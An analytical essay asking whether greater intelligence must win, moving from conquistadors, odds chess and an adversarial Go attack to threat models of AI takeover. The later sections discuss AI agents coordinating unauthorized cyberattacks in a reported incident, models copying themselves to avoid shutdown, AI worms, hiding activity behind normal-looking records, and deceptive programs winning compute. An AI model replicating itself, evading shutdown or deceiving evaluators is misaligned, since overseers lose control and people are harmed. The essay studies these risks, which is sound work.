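In April 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, including more than 200,000 in its capital, Tenochtitlan. Cortés entered the city as a guest, took the emperor hostage and ruled through him for a time. The inhabitants rebelled in 1520 and drove the Spaniards out with heavy losses, but Cortés came back the next year and won.

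Cortés won by persuading other people to fight the Aztecs with him. For the final assault, Kokotajlo gives him about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. The Spaniards made up about 1% of their own side, and the two armies may have been nearly equal in size. Under Lanchester's square law, 1,000 Spaniards fighting 80,000 warriors alone would each have had to be 6,400 times as effective as their opponents to match them.

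Francisco Pizarro had only 168 soldiers when he entered the Inca empire in 1532, during a civil war and a devastating plague. He invited the emperor to a meeting, ambushed him and used him as a hostage. The Spaniards then ruled through puppet emperors. One of them, Manco Inca, rebelled and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements but failed to retake the capital. Spain's control wasn't complete until 1572.

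The third commander, Afonso de Albuquerque, usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers. By 1513 he had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, although some of his opponents had more cannons. He did this without help from plague or civil war. But he was trying to hold ports and control trade, which is much easier than ruling empires.

Kokotajlo attributes the Spanish and Portuguese conquests to a combination of somewhat better technology and better strategy and diplomacy. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would have conquered Mexico. The Spaniards and Portuguese had experience of invading unfamiliar societies, whereas their opponents had never met anyone like them. The Inca emperor, for example, badly misjudged what Pizarro would dare to do.

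None of this requires the invaders to have been more intelligent. Under the definition of intelligence that holds resources and information fixed, steel and ships are resources, and experience of earlier conquests is information. As in Grace's comparison of Alice and Bob, the advantage came from what a society had accumulated. By comparison, the Dutch had warned Japan's government that an American fleet was coming in 1853, and Japan kept its independence and adopted Western technology within a few decades.

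Critics of Kokotajlo's essay thought that disease explained the American conquests better. He at first agreed to limit his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew the limitation after reading three histories. He argued mainly that the native empires would still have vastly outnumbered the Spaniards after losing 90% of their people. Critics replied that a society that loses 90% of its people loses more than 90% of its power, because nobody is left to give orders, grow food or organize a defense.

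Kokotajlo also pointed out that Cortés captured the emperor before smallpox reached the Aztecs, and that the disease killed Cortés's native allies as well. This is true, but Cortés lost the city before the epidemic and conquered it afterwards. He also gained tens of thousands of allies in between, so we can't tell from the Mexican case how much the disease and the allies each contributed. Afonso's victories are the best evidence that disease wasn't necessary, though only for taking ports.

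Historians also disagree with Kokotajlo about how small the technological advantage was. Commenters quoted one military historian who thought Native American armies were thousands of years behind those of Europe and Asia in military technology. He thought horses, steel or disciplined formations alone would probably have been enough, and that a Roman legion might have done as well as Cortés. He also said that practically nothing else in the Indian Ocean could beat Portuguese warships. Kokotajlo answered a similar point in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, noting that many Spaniards swapped their metal armor for Aztec cloth armor, which was more comfortable and nearly as good. Spanish guns took two minutes to reload, and the Spaniards came close to destruction several times.

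In the same talk, he said that each victory in a conquest brings new allies for the next battle. One listener suggested that this works like an epidemic. Once an invader's advantage is large enough for each victory to make the next one possible, how far the conquest spreads depends mostly on how many people there are to conquer. A small difference in skill could then determine whether an invader takes a continent or nothing.

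Luck matters a lot in such a process. If each success enlarges the army by half, a force of 500 needs 14 successes to exceed 100,000. With a 95% chance of surviving each step, it has only a 49% chance of surviving all 14. When someone asked about conquistadors who failed, Kokotajlo guessed that between six and twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or other causes. He argued that luck couldn't explain three huge successes from one small region in one generation. That seems right, but we can conclude from those successes only that a small force can sometimes win, not how often it does.

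### When both sides get smarter

Predators and prey are a simple case in which intelligence on one side meets intelligence on the other. The standard mathematical model, named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, has x prey and y predators:

dx/dt = a × x − b × x × y and dy/dt = c × x × y − d × y

Here a is the rate at which prey multiply, b is how quickly predators kill them, c is how quickly kills turn into new predators, and d is the predators' death rate. The two populations rise and fall around a balance point of d/c prey and a/b predators. If the predators become twice as good at hunting, b and c both double, which halves both populations at the balance point. Better hunting doesn't give the predators more control here, because they need the prey they kill for food.

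Fioretti and Policarpi (2020), in *The Less Intelligent the Elements, the More Intelligent the Whole*, gave the animals in this model behavior of varying sophistication. In one version, both predators and prey could predict by linear extrapolation, which means assuming that change will continue at its present rate. Both species survived, and their populations grew indefinitely.

Endless growth is impossible on a real planet, so the simulation provides little evidence about who would win once food ran short. But it is a counterexample to the idea that adding intelligence to a conflict must produce a winner. Fioretti and Policarpi also found that complex collective behavior generally emerges more readily from simple agents, so a group's intelligence can't be inferred from that of its members.

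### Chess with missing pieces

Chess players traditionally even out a difference in skill by having the stronger player start with fewer pieces. They call this handicap "odds", so a player who gives knight odds starts without a knight. This makes chess unusually good for measuring how much skill is worth in resources. However, chess measures skill at only one task, and chess programs like Deep Blue score poorly on the Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence.

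In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal tested how large a handicap an ordinary player needs against Stockfish 14, one of the strongest chess programs. On the Elo scale used for chess ratings, every 400 points of difference multiplies the stronger player's odds of winning by ten. With titotal at about 1,100 and Stockfish at about 3,549, titotal would have one chance in 1.3 million of winning a game without a handicap.

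An extra queen was enough to reverse this. Players conventionally count a queen as 9 points, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1. Without its queen, Stockfish had 30 points to titotal's 39, and titotal won about nine games out of ten. When Stockfish played without its two bishops, titotal won two games out of four. When it played without a rook, titotal's first win came after roughly 50 games, and when it played without a knight, titotal lost every game.

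The winning method was to play safely and trade pieces whenever possible. If both sides lose all their knights and bishops, a lead of 39 to 30 becomes 27 to 18, so the player with the extra queen has 50% more material instead of 30%. There are also fewer pieces left to set traps with. A stronger side that understands its position can therefore simplify a contest and turn a modest lead into a decisive one. As titotal puts it, there will always be some imbalance of resources that no amount of intelligence can overcome.

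That may be true, but the experiment put the limit in the wrong place. Stockfish chooses moves as if its opponent will reply perfectly. This works poorly without a queen, because the program then rates every move as losing and has no reason to prefer moves that would confuse a person. Leela Chess Zero's developers trained versions of their own chess program for games with missing pieces. According to a comment on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, these versions trained against networks that imitate human players. They avoid trades and aim for positions where people tend to make mistakes.

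The results improved quickly. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports the match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, and its *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports the one against Awonder Liang. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the programs on his home computers, reports the games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025). The times below are for each player, and the extra seconds are added after every move.

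| Leela's handicap | Opponent | Time | Score (Leela first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Lenderman | 15 minutes + 10 seconds | 15–3 |
| Knight | Liang | 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 8–2 |
| Knight | Liang | Longer games | 1.5–2.5 |
| Knight | Benjamin | 1 hour + 30 seconds | 3.5–4.5 |
| Knight | Nakamura | Blitz (a few minutes) | 14–2 |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | 17 players in Jerusalem | 90 minutes + 30 seconds | 22–9 |
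| Queen for a knight | Jeffery Xiong | 3 minutes + 1 second | 14–20 |

The Jerusalem games, described in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), are the most reliable. They took place in November 2025 under conditions that ruled out cheating, and the players could win prize money. The players' average rating was 2,166, which is expert level, and the strongest was an international master, the title below grandmaster. Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, even though it played at blitz speed with up to 12 games going at once. Every human who won had an accuracy of at least 97%, a measure of how closely a player's moves match those a strong program would choose. Some players lost with an accuracy above 90%.

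In the last match in the table, Leela started without its queen and its opponent without a knight. Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 games in a row. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slower of the permitted speeds. Only Xiong, whose official blitz rating is above 2,700, succeeded, and he had a losing record on his first day. When Leela gives up its queen and the human gives up nothing, the human now needs to be close to international master strength just to break even in blitz. A player of titotal's strength would have little chance at that speed.

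Longer games helped the humans a lot. Liang didn't win any of his ten blitz games, but he won one of the four longer games and drew the other three. Kaufman estimates that the Jerusalem time limit was worth about 600 rating points compared with blitz at rook odds. In a 40-move game, that limit gives each player about 25 times as long to think, so each doubling of thinking time was worth roughly 130 points.

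The chess programmer Christopher Whittington objected that blitz games prove very little, since people easily make silly mistakes when they have to hurry. Kaufman (2026) replied in *Queen for Knight challenge* that Leela's rating would probably be several hundred points lower in long games, but that long games for money are hard to organize and easier to cheat in. The online records also make Leela look stronger than it is. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that players who keep winning move on to a smaller advantage or stop, while players who keep losing carry on. People also copy Leela's fast pace when they could take their time.

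Another participant in that discussion, Graham Laight, pointed out that a player who is a queen ahead for a knight would win with good play, so Leela can win only if its opponent blunders. Extra skill helps Leela cause blunders, but it can't help against someone who doesn't make them. At large enough odds, even a perfect player would lose to a very good one, so chess limits what intelligence can achieve from a bad position, and that limit depends on how many mistakes the opponent makes.

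An advantage in resources is also worth more to a better player. Kaufman, quoted by titotal, estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master, perhaps 600 to a player rated 1,800 and only about 50 to an average eight-year-old. Weak players lose pieces so often that starting with one more hardly matters. If David is rich but barely competent, a clever Charlotte has a good chance of overcoming his lead. If both improve equally, his lead may become more valuable.

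A weaker player can also settle for not losing. Pablo Ignacio Restrepo, whose online chess rating is 2,082, played 14 games against Leela at rook odds. He lost nine and drew five, as many draws as Nakamura got in his 14 games. In several games, Restrepo blocked the board with pawns and Leela couldn't find a way through, so he moved his king back and forth until the game was drawn. If a less intelligent side already has what it wants, a permanent deadlock may be as good as a victory.

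### A weak program that beat superhuman Go players

The more skilled player can lose even when both sides have equal pieces. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo, which plays the board game Go far better than any human. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. In later versions of the work, the attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Yet human amateurs could easily beat the original attacker.

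Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, and they capture a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker lures the Go program KataGo into building a group that forms a closed loop, and gradually surrounds the loop. KataGo treats the group as safe until it is too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the method and beat top programs without a computer's help. He even won after giving one of them a nine-stone head start, which would normally mean almost certain defeat against any top player.

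The commenters on the Game of Life imagined a pattern that breaks through one opponent's defenses and is useful for nothing else, and the attack is a real example of one. But the attacker had important advantages. It trained against a fixed copy of KataGo, could use that copy to predict KataGo's replies, and could lose as many practice games as it needed. KataGo couldn't learn from its defeats during play, whereas a human professional who lost two games in the same strange way would probably start watching for it.

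Pelrine's victories can also be read as wins for the more intelligent player, if intelligence is measured broadly. He is worse than KataGo at Go but better at almost everything else, including understanding why a trick works and applying it to a program he has never attacked. This reading doesn't fit the attacking program, which had no general ability. But people designed its training, so, as with grey goo, one can ask whether the credit belongs to the device or to its makers.

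The weakness has been hard to remove. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, tried training on positions from the attack, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different kind of neural network. Some of these defenses stopped the known attacks. But when the researchers trained new attackers against each defended program, the attackers still won at least roughly four games in five, mostly with variations on the same loop attack. A less intelligent rival with enough time to search might find a similar weakness in other systems that perform well on average, though we can't tell from Go programs how common such weaknesses are in systems that learn as they compete.

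### How large a handicap can skill overcome?

The handicaps in chess were small by the conventional count of pieces. Leela's opponents in Jerusalem started with about 15% more material, and those in the queen-for-knight games with 20% more. A 30% lead was enough for titotal to beat Stockfish. Kokotajlo estimates that Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as Tenochtitlan had, but Cortés used other people's armies to remove most of that difference before he won the final battle. His victory therefore doesn't show that skill counts for more in war than in chess.

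Chess may understate what intelligence can do, partly because its rules forbid most of the ways in which Charlotte was supposed to gain on David. Leela can't recruit its opponent's pieces, invent better ones or hide until it is stronger. It also can't reinvest its gains for years, because a game is over in a few hours. As titotal acknowledges, secrets, new technology and betrayal all tend to favor the more intelligent side.

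Other rules make skill look more powerful than it would be elsewhere. Leela sees the whole board and has practiced against imitations of the people it plays. It can also keep playing after a loss, whereas a conqueror who loses may not get another chance. Leela won 58% of its rook-odds games in Jerusalem. At that rate, it would win five in a row only about 7% of the time. The human players also couldn't refuse to play, add pieces or unplug the computer.

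The most important restriction may be the ban on outside help. The organizers in Jerusalem made sure nobody could consult a chess program, because a player with an extra rook and a free copy of Stockfish would almost certainly beat Leela. In a contest over real resources, the less intelligent side could use every tool it had.

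## Could AI systems short of superintelligence overpower humanity first?

An AI short of superintelligence could be as intelligent as a person or less intelligent. A human-level AI might overpower humanity by being fast, cheap to run and numerous. A less intelligent AI would need some other advantage, such as copying itself faster than anyone could stop it. Evidence that one of these could happen is often not evidence that the other could.

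### Would weaker AI act before superintelligence?

Yudkowsky expects that the AI that overpowers humanity will be extremely capable. The essay *Set Sail For Fail?* quotes a scenario he gave in 2022, in which an AI gets access to the internet, tricks or bribes someone into helping it make a molecular factory, and uses the factory to build self-replicating machines that kill everyone. He called this his "lower-bound model" of what a sufficiently powerful intelligence could do.

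Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI pursue the goals people intend, disagreed in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepted that AI might take power in a sudden coup. But he expected that by the time any AI could win with nanotechnology, other AI systems would have killed people "in more boring ways" or greatly advanced human research. He reasoned that developers keep training AI to do impressive things, so AI that can do something slightly less impressive should arrive before AI that can build nanotechnology. He also thought that speed and low cost would let AI transform the world while it was still worse than people in many important ways.

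Christiano says Yudkowsky expects sharp jumps in ability. Yudkowsky also imagines AI systems that hide their abilities until they can win, and that improve themselves extremely fast before they surpass people at other kinds of research. If he is right, weaker systems would have little time to act and a good reason to wait.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about how long the stage before superintelligence lasts. Suppose AI becomes able to overpower people by ordinary means, and from then on has a 10% chance per year of doing so until someone builds a superintelligence. If superintelligence arrives three years later, the weaker AI has a 27% chance of winning first. If it arrives three weeks later, the chance is about 0.6%.

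Events since 2022 fit Christiano's view somewhat better. AI systems have made important discoveries, such as the new method for 3-SAT, but nobody has built the machines in Yudkowsky's scenario. Some AI systems have also misbehaved while still unable to overpower humanity. Erin Crawley and Hidenori Tanaka's *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) describes an incident that OpenAI reported in August 2026, in which AI agents set up a message board on the company's internal systems, shared security flaws they had found and coordinated unauthorized attacks on other organizations' computers.

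The agents were trying to earn task rewards, which is very different from trying to take over the world. And if some other AI were successfully hiding its abilities, there would be no incident to report. The case therefore shows that AI can misbehave before it can win, but is weak evidence about what more capable systems will do.

### How many copies could run at once?

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems no smarter than people could still defeat humanity by outnumbering it. Creating an AI takes far more computation than running it, so a developer that has just trained one has enough hardware to run a huge number of copies.

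Karnofsky based his estimate on a report by Ajeya Cotra, who had tried to forecast when AI would be able to transform the world. He assumed that training a human-level AI would take 10³⁰ elementary calculations and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ per second:

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 317 million years

The training hardware could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That is roughly 6% of the world's working-age population, and more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, or find ways to run more copies on the same hardware, and their number might soon reach billions. The initial number depends on the ratio of the computation used for training to the computation needed to run each copy. If each copy needed ten times as much computation, there would be only about 30 million at first.

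Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives a more recent estimate in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He expects that the resources used to train a powerful AI could run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and that computing clusters will be large enough for this by about 2027. A million such copies could do as much work as 10 to 100 million people. This is not far below Karnofsky's estimate, and the date is about nine years earlier. But he notes that the copies may have to wait for the physical world or for other software, so their speed won't always help.

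Companies have run far fewer agents together in practice. Crawley and Tanaka report that OpenAI used about 10,000 at once to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. This is about a thirty-thousandth of Karnofsky's number, but it was a single project, so it doesn't show how many agents the company's hardware could have supported.

*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a response to Karnofsky, finds an AI takeover plausible but doubts that such large numbers of copies are critical to the argument. That seems right, because the danger also depends on what the copies can access. A few thousand skilled agents controlling a power grid might be more dangerous than millions without that control.

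A more serious weakness is that hundreds of millions of copies would have to act together to overpower anyone, and Karnofsky explicitly assumes that they would. He considers the objection that many companies and governments will have their own AI systems, which will balance each other, and answers that only the totals matter if AI systems are willing to cooperate against people. But whether they would cooperate is the point in dispute. AI systems from different developers might have different goals, and people could use some of them to catch the others. Copies of a single model might cooperate more easily, but a single flaw could also disable them all.

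Karnofsky thinks that a large population of AI systems could avoid being switched off, for instance by recruiting people to rent servers for it or by using a company's hardware while making the company's records look normal. Keeping the number of AI systems small wouldn't remove the danger, because if most of the world's computers were free, an AI that escaped could fill them with copies of itself.

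Christiano thinks AI systems that people can trust might be a solution. They would do profitable work and use the spare resources, which would leave less for a hostile AI to grow on. But this would make the problem worse if people trusted the wrong systems, because those systems would already occupy the hardware.

*Set Sail For Fail?* also argues that AI could be very dangerous without nanotechnology, rapid self-improvement or superhuman powers of persuasion, because speed, perfect memory and better strategic planning would be enough. The essay considers an AI with the explicit goal of making the Earth uninhabitable, so it examines what AI could do, not whether it would want to. It also assumes that the AI understands the world much better than people do. Like Karnofsky's argument, it supports the claim that something short of superintelligence could win, but not that something less intelligent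 than people could.

### The case for worrying about unintelligent AI

Shah and Krueger discussed that further possibility in the comments on Krueger's *Let's talk about convergent rationality*. Shah objected that developers are trying to increase intelligence, not replication, and that Krueger hadn't named a specific threat. He compared Krueger's concern to a more absurd one, that aliens once buried a weapon that will explode tomorrow, which might be true but gives nobody a reason to act differently.

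Krueger answered that society is largely trying to make AI as competitive as possible at narrow, profitable tasks, which may reward many traits besides intelligence. AI systems might also create replicators by accident, without anyone noticing in time. An AI with serious flaws could still outmaneuver people if it was much better than them at the few skills that mattered. He thought this was a reason to be more suspicious of systems that seem harmless.

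Shah's description of what developers want is less accurate now than it was in 2019. As Crawley and Tanaka point out, companies explicitly train some recent models to delegate work to other agents. Developers may not want AI to spread as fast as possible, but they want it to be good at organizing large numbers of agents.

An agent might also copy itself simply to do an ordinary job well. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test in which an agent has to balance the load on an AI service, and the testers check whether it replicates itself. In another test, an automated process keeps shutting services down to free up resources. Both tests are realistic examples of how Krueger's accident might begin.

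### AI agents that copy themselves

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* defines self-replication as an AI agent setting up a complete working copy of itself on another machine without human supervision. The copy has to include the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces, and the software that runs them. For the population of agents to grow, the copies also have to be able to help make further copies, and the agents have to make copies faster than people shut them down.

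In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, released RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills an AI would need to copy itself. The best models could do many of the tasks. But they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running for a long time, so the institute concluded that they weren't yet a credible threat.

Other researchers got more worrying results. Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) reports that Xudong Pan, a computer scientist at Fudan University in Shanghai, and his colleagues tested 32 models, 11 of which copied themselves after prompts such as an instruction to avoid being killed. Such an instruction strongly encourages copying, so the result is better evidence of what the models could do than of what they would do unprompted.

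In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed two studies of AI replication and found that their results conflicted. They rated the evidence "speculative", which describes the quality of the research, not how likely replication is. Their review covers only models available up to mid-2025, and they warn that such assessments may always lag behind the newest systems.

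Later work has strengthened the evidence. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes two dangers: people might deliberately release self-replicating agents, or agents might start copying themselves on their own initiative. It warns that even people with few resources may soon be able to release such agents. Agents have tried to copy themselves on their own initiative, but the attempts the paper mentions happened in controlled tests.

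Researchers have also built AI worms, programs that use AI to spread from computer to computer. *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026) describes a laboratory prototype that learns as it spreads. *'You can't patch your way out of it'* (Page, 2026) describes a cheap AI worm that needs no human guidance and reports that experts disagree about how alarming it is. In October 2026, researchers at Anthropic warned that small AI models could soon clone themselves and infect smart televisions and household appliances, according to CBS News' *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices*.

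Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considers this threat less novel than it seems, because ordinary computer worms already spread by themselves without any intelligence. But an ordinary worm usually relies on particular flaws and stops spreading when people fix them, while an AI worm could look for a different flaw in each machine. This matches the Game of Life commenters' argument that a controller needs more intelligence in more varied surroundings.

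More intelligence also has a disadvantage for a worm that carries its own model. Even at half a byte per weight, a model with 14 billion weights takes up about 7 gigabytes, which is more memory than many household devices have. A model a tenth of that size needs only 0.7 gigabytes. It would be worse at breaking into well-protected computers, but it could run on many more devices, so the less intelligent worm might spread further.

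An agent may be able to reproduce without copying a model. In 2026 people concerned about AI risk began to discuss such agents, which they called "personality self-replicators". An agent's behavior depends partly on files that describe its character and goals and record what it has done. If the agent puts those files on another machine and connects them to any suitable model, something very like the original agent starts running there. The files can change from copy to copy, and the versions that spread best become more common. Unlike bacteria, these agents could also plan how to spread and rewrite their own files to spread better.

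However well a personality self-replicator evolves, the abilities of its underlying model limit what it can do. A company that owns the model can cut off the replicators' access if it can tell them from ordinary customers. It can't do this with models that anyone can download.

So far there is little sign of AI populations sustaining themselves outside laboratories. Crawley and Tanaka wrote in October 2026 that nobody had yet observed an AI population grow out of control. The closest case they mention is the OpenAI incident, in which agents recruited other AI systems that were already running. AI worms are now an answer to Shah's demand for a specific and plausible threat, but it is a separate question whether a worm could overpower humanity rather than just cause enormous damage.

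### When more agents make up for less intelligence

A large group of agents might be able to spread when a small group of the same agents couldn't. Crawley and Tanaka show how this could happen in a simple mathematical model. Agents repeatedly try to break into computers and use them to run more agents. If the agents work separately, each with a chance q of success, the population grows only if

q > μ/κ

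where μ is the fraction of agents lost in each round and κ is the average number of new agents that each success adds. The size of the population makes no difference, because gains and losses rise in proportion to it.

If the agents work together, they can divide up the search and share what they find, so their chance of success rises with their number N. Crawley and Tanaka assume that it follows

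p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N/N₀)^(−β)

where p₀ is the chance of success for a group of size N₀ that somebody has tested, and β measures how much extra agents help. A success now adds κ new agents for each existing one. The population grows if p(N) is above μ/κ, which happens when N is greater than

N₀ × ((1 − p₀) / (1 − μ/κ))^(1/β)

In their example, a laboratory tests 16 agents, which succeed 10% of the time but need to succeed 20% of the time to replace their losses. The population dies out, so the model looks safe. If β is 0.035, doubling the number of agents reduces the chance of failure by only 2.4%. Even so, a population of more than about 463 agents would grow, though each agent is no more capable than before.

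The threshold is very sensitive to these numbers. Doubling β would lower it from 463 to 86. If people shut agents down 50% faster, so that the agents had to succeed 30% of the time, the threshold would rise to about 21,000. Moderately better defenses, or moderately better teamwork among the agents, could therefore make a very large difference.

The model leaves out several things that would slow the agents down. It assumes they never run short of computers to break into and that a large population is no easier to detect than a small one. If detection became easier as the population grew, it might never grow large enough to outpace its losses. Crawley and Tanaka say they don't know whether any current population is near a threshold. OpenAI's published data on how teams of agents perform at cybersecurity tasks go up to only 16 agents, although the company has run thousands at once for other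 purposes. Crawley and Tanaka recommend that developers increase the number of agents gradually and measure how their abilities change.

If intelligence is defined with resources held fixed, a population of agents that crossed the threshold would owe its growth to resources, not intelligence. This would be a clear case of numbers substituting for intelligence. The agents would still need some skill, because adding agents helps only if they can divide up the work.

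### Evolution among AI systems that design their successors

Harmful traits could also build up over many generations as AI systems design their own replacements. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models this as a branching tree. Each program designs successors, which may have little in common with it, and no line of descent returns to an earlier design. People can't choose what a program designs, but they decide how much computing power its descendants get, which Harris calls the program's fitness.

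Fitness doesn't have to increase in this model. If each program designs a single successor slightly worse than itself, fitness can fall to zero. A program's own fitness matters less in the long run than the average growth of its whole line. For example, a line that alternately quadruples and halves doubles every two generations. A line that always grows by 50% overtakes it, because it grows 2.25-fold in the same time.

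Harris proves that almost the whole population ends up close to the highest fitness that any design can reach if two conditions hold:

- Fitness has an upper limit.
- Every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness as the original and only ever produces more copies of itself.

The locked copies preserve a good design even if its other successors are worse. If one locked line doubles each generation and another grows by 50%, the ratio of the faster line's size to the slower line's grows by a factor of about 315 in 20 generations.

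Under these conditions, locked copies also take over the population. The eventual winners have therefore stopped improving themselves, whereas Land predicted that AI devoted to self-improvement would outcompete everything else. But this result depends partly on the assumptions that locked copies never start designing again and that fitness has a limit, which eventually leaves little to gain from further design. Without that limit, a new design can keep overtaking all the locked copies, and a large share of its successors may have very low fitness.

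People might also give computing power to the wrong programs. Harris models a program's fitness as the sum of its real capability and its success at deceiving the people who evaluate it, and assumes that successors inherit the two traits independently. Under the same two conditions, both traits rise to their highest reachable values. If real capability contributes up to 10 points and deception up to 3, the population's fitness approaches 13. Harris suggests using objective tests instead of human judgment to decide which programs get computing power. Programs might still exploit flaws in the tests, but they would gain nothing by deceiving people.

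Deception could help a less capable program win if more deceptive programs tended to be less capable, but Harris rules out this tradeoff by assuming that deception and capability are independent. Suppose the best honest program earns 10 points, while another is less capable but more deceptive, earning 7 points for capability and 5 for deception. The second program gets more computing power because it has 12 points in total, even though it is worse at its job.

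Harris's model leaves out communication between AI systems, programs that adapt to their rivals or to people, and designs that combine features of several ancestors. It also depends on people controlling the computers. If agents could take computers for themselves, as in Crawley and Tanaka's model, their fitness would depend on how well they spread, whatever people thought of them.

### What a less intelligent AI would need

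These arguments suggest five conditions that would help a less intelligent AI to win:

- It has many copies that work together.
- It acts much faster than people do.
- People have already given it access to money, machines or weapons.
- People depend on it too much to shut it down.
- People respond slowly, because they don't recognize the danger or can't agree on what to do.

A slow human response is more dangerous when the AI is fast. An AI that works at 100 times human speed does 300 days' worth of work in the three days people spend deciding whether to act. If the number of copies doubles every day, a ten-day delay lets it grow about a thousandfold.

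Access can matter more than either. *Set Sail For Fail?* points out that a data center full of advanced AI could do almost nothing in the middle of the Amazon jungle. It becomes dangerous in a connected society, where anonymous customers can rent computers and people deal with each other through screens. An AI that already runs factories or weapons has much less left to take over. In the race between a fast-growing side and one with a head start, this access lowers the decisive threshold, so a less intelligent competitor needs a much smaller lead to reach it first.

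People might grant this access quickly. Karnofsky expects companies to use AI throughout the economy because it is profitable, possibly including in large numbers of robots and weapons. Christiano guessed that AI would go from helping only with research to controlling everything in less than a year. An AI wouldn't have to be clever to benefit from this, because it would start with powers that others had built up, like the ruler of ordinary ability who inherits an autocratic state.

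Dependence makes it harder to take the access back. If hospitals, banks and power companies couldn't function without an AI, shutting it down might cause a disaster, and people might put up with a lot of bad behavior first. Karnofsky adds that people who did shut down hostile AI systems would struggle to get any use out of their servers and robots, while AI systems elsewhere kept growing. But an AI may also depend on people. If it can't repair power stations or make chips, it needs people to keep doing so and would lose by destroying them.

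Karnofsky expects some warning signs but thinks they might not be enough. In civil wars and revolutions, people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance to succeed together. A few incidents of AI systems stealing or lying might not persuade the world to stop using them. The OpenAI incident gives some support to both sides. People discovered what the agents had done, and outside researchers investigated it, but only after the agents had attacked other organizations.

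A human-level AI could plausibly benefit from all five conditions, and it could use its intelligence to bring some of them about, for example by persuading people to give it more access. An AI less intelligent than people would depend much more on conditions that people had already created. It might spread widely through badly protected computers by itself, but it could probably gain control over people only if they had connected those computers to systems they depend on to survive. Limits on access and practiced shutdown procedures would help against both kinds of AI, and the less intelligent kind would be less likely to find a way around them.

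## If a less intelligent system wins first, does its victory last?

Suppose a less intelligent AI, or a replicator with no intelligence at all, did overpower humanity. Its victory could have four sequels:

- The win is permanent, because every smarter competitor is dead or nobody ever built it.
- The winner becomes more intelligent, either by improving itself or because selection favors its smarter descendants.
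- Something smarter displaces the winner, from elsewhere or from within.
- Technology reaches its physical limits, so extra intelligence adds little and everyone keeps roughly the share of resources they already have.

The claim that greater intelligence wins in the long run holds up if the less intelligent winner gets smarter or loses to a smarter rival. It fails if smarter rivals keep competing and the winner stays in control anyway. If no rivals are left, the claim is never tested.

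### Removing every smarter rival

Killing all humans might not make a victory permanent, because another intelligent species could evolve. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) puts the chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilization at more than 50%, since the Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years. Nobody can check this guess, because technological intelligence has evolved only once that we know of. But there seems to be enough time, since the earliest mammals lived only about 200 million years before people.

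Intelligence would be much less likely to evolve again if only microbes survived. Evolution took more than three billion years to get from microbes to people, and the Earth probably won't stay habitable for that long. So the more of the biosphere grey goo ate, the longer its victory would last, even if the goo itself ran out of energy and stopped.

A winner with some intelligence could also guard against new rivals. Forethought describes one method, taken from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A ruler writes a constitution, trains an AI to enforce it, gives that AI control of the police and the army, and stores copies of it in many places. As the working versions learn and change, the unchanged copies check that those versions still enforce the same rules. Forethought's example is Stalin, who could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with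 copies of an AI that closely imitated him.

The ruler in this scheme could be less intelligent than both the people he defeated and his own enforcers. He is like David, who has enough money to hire Charlotte, and he keeps power only while his enforcers stay loyal.

The guard also has to last, and with any constant risk of failure it would eventually fail. But if the risk is 1% in the first century and halves in every century after that, the chance that the guard ever fails is below 2%. In principle, then, a winner could keep control permanently without perfect security as long as it kept improving its guard, but that takes some intelligence, which goo doesn't have.

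### Would the winner become more intelligent?

A less intelligent system that wins might not stay less intelligent. Krueger discussed what he calls the convergent rationality thesis in the same post where he raised the possibility of something like grey goo. The thesis says that AI systems become more rational as they become more capable. By "rational" he means roughly that a system chooses actions for their consequences, as an agent with goals does.

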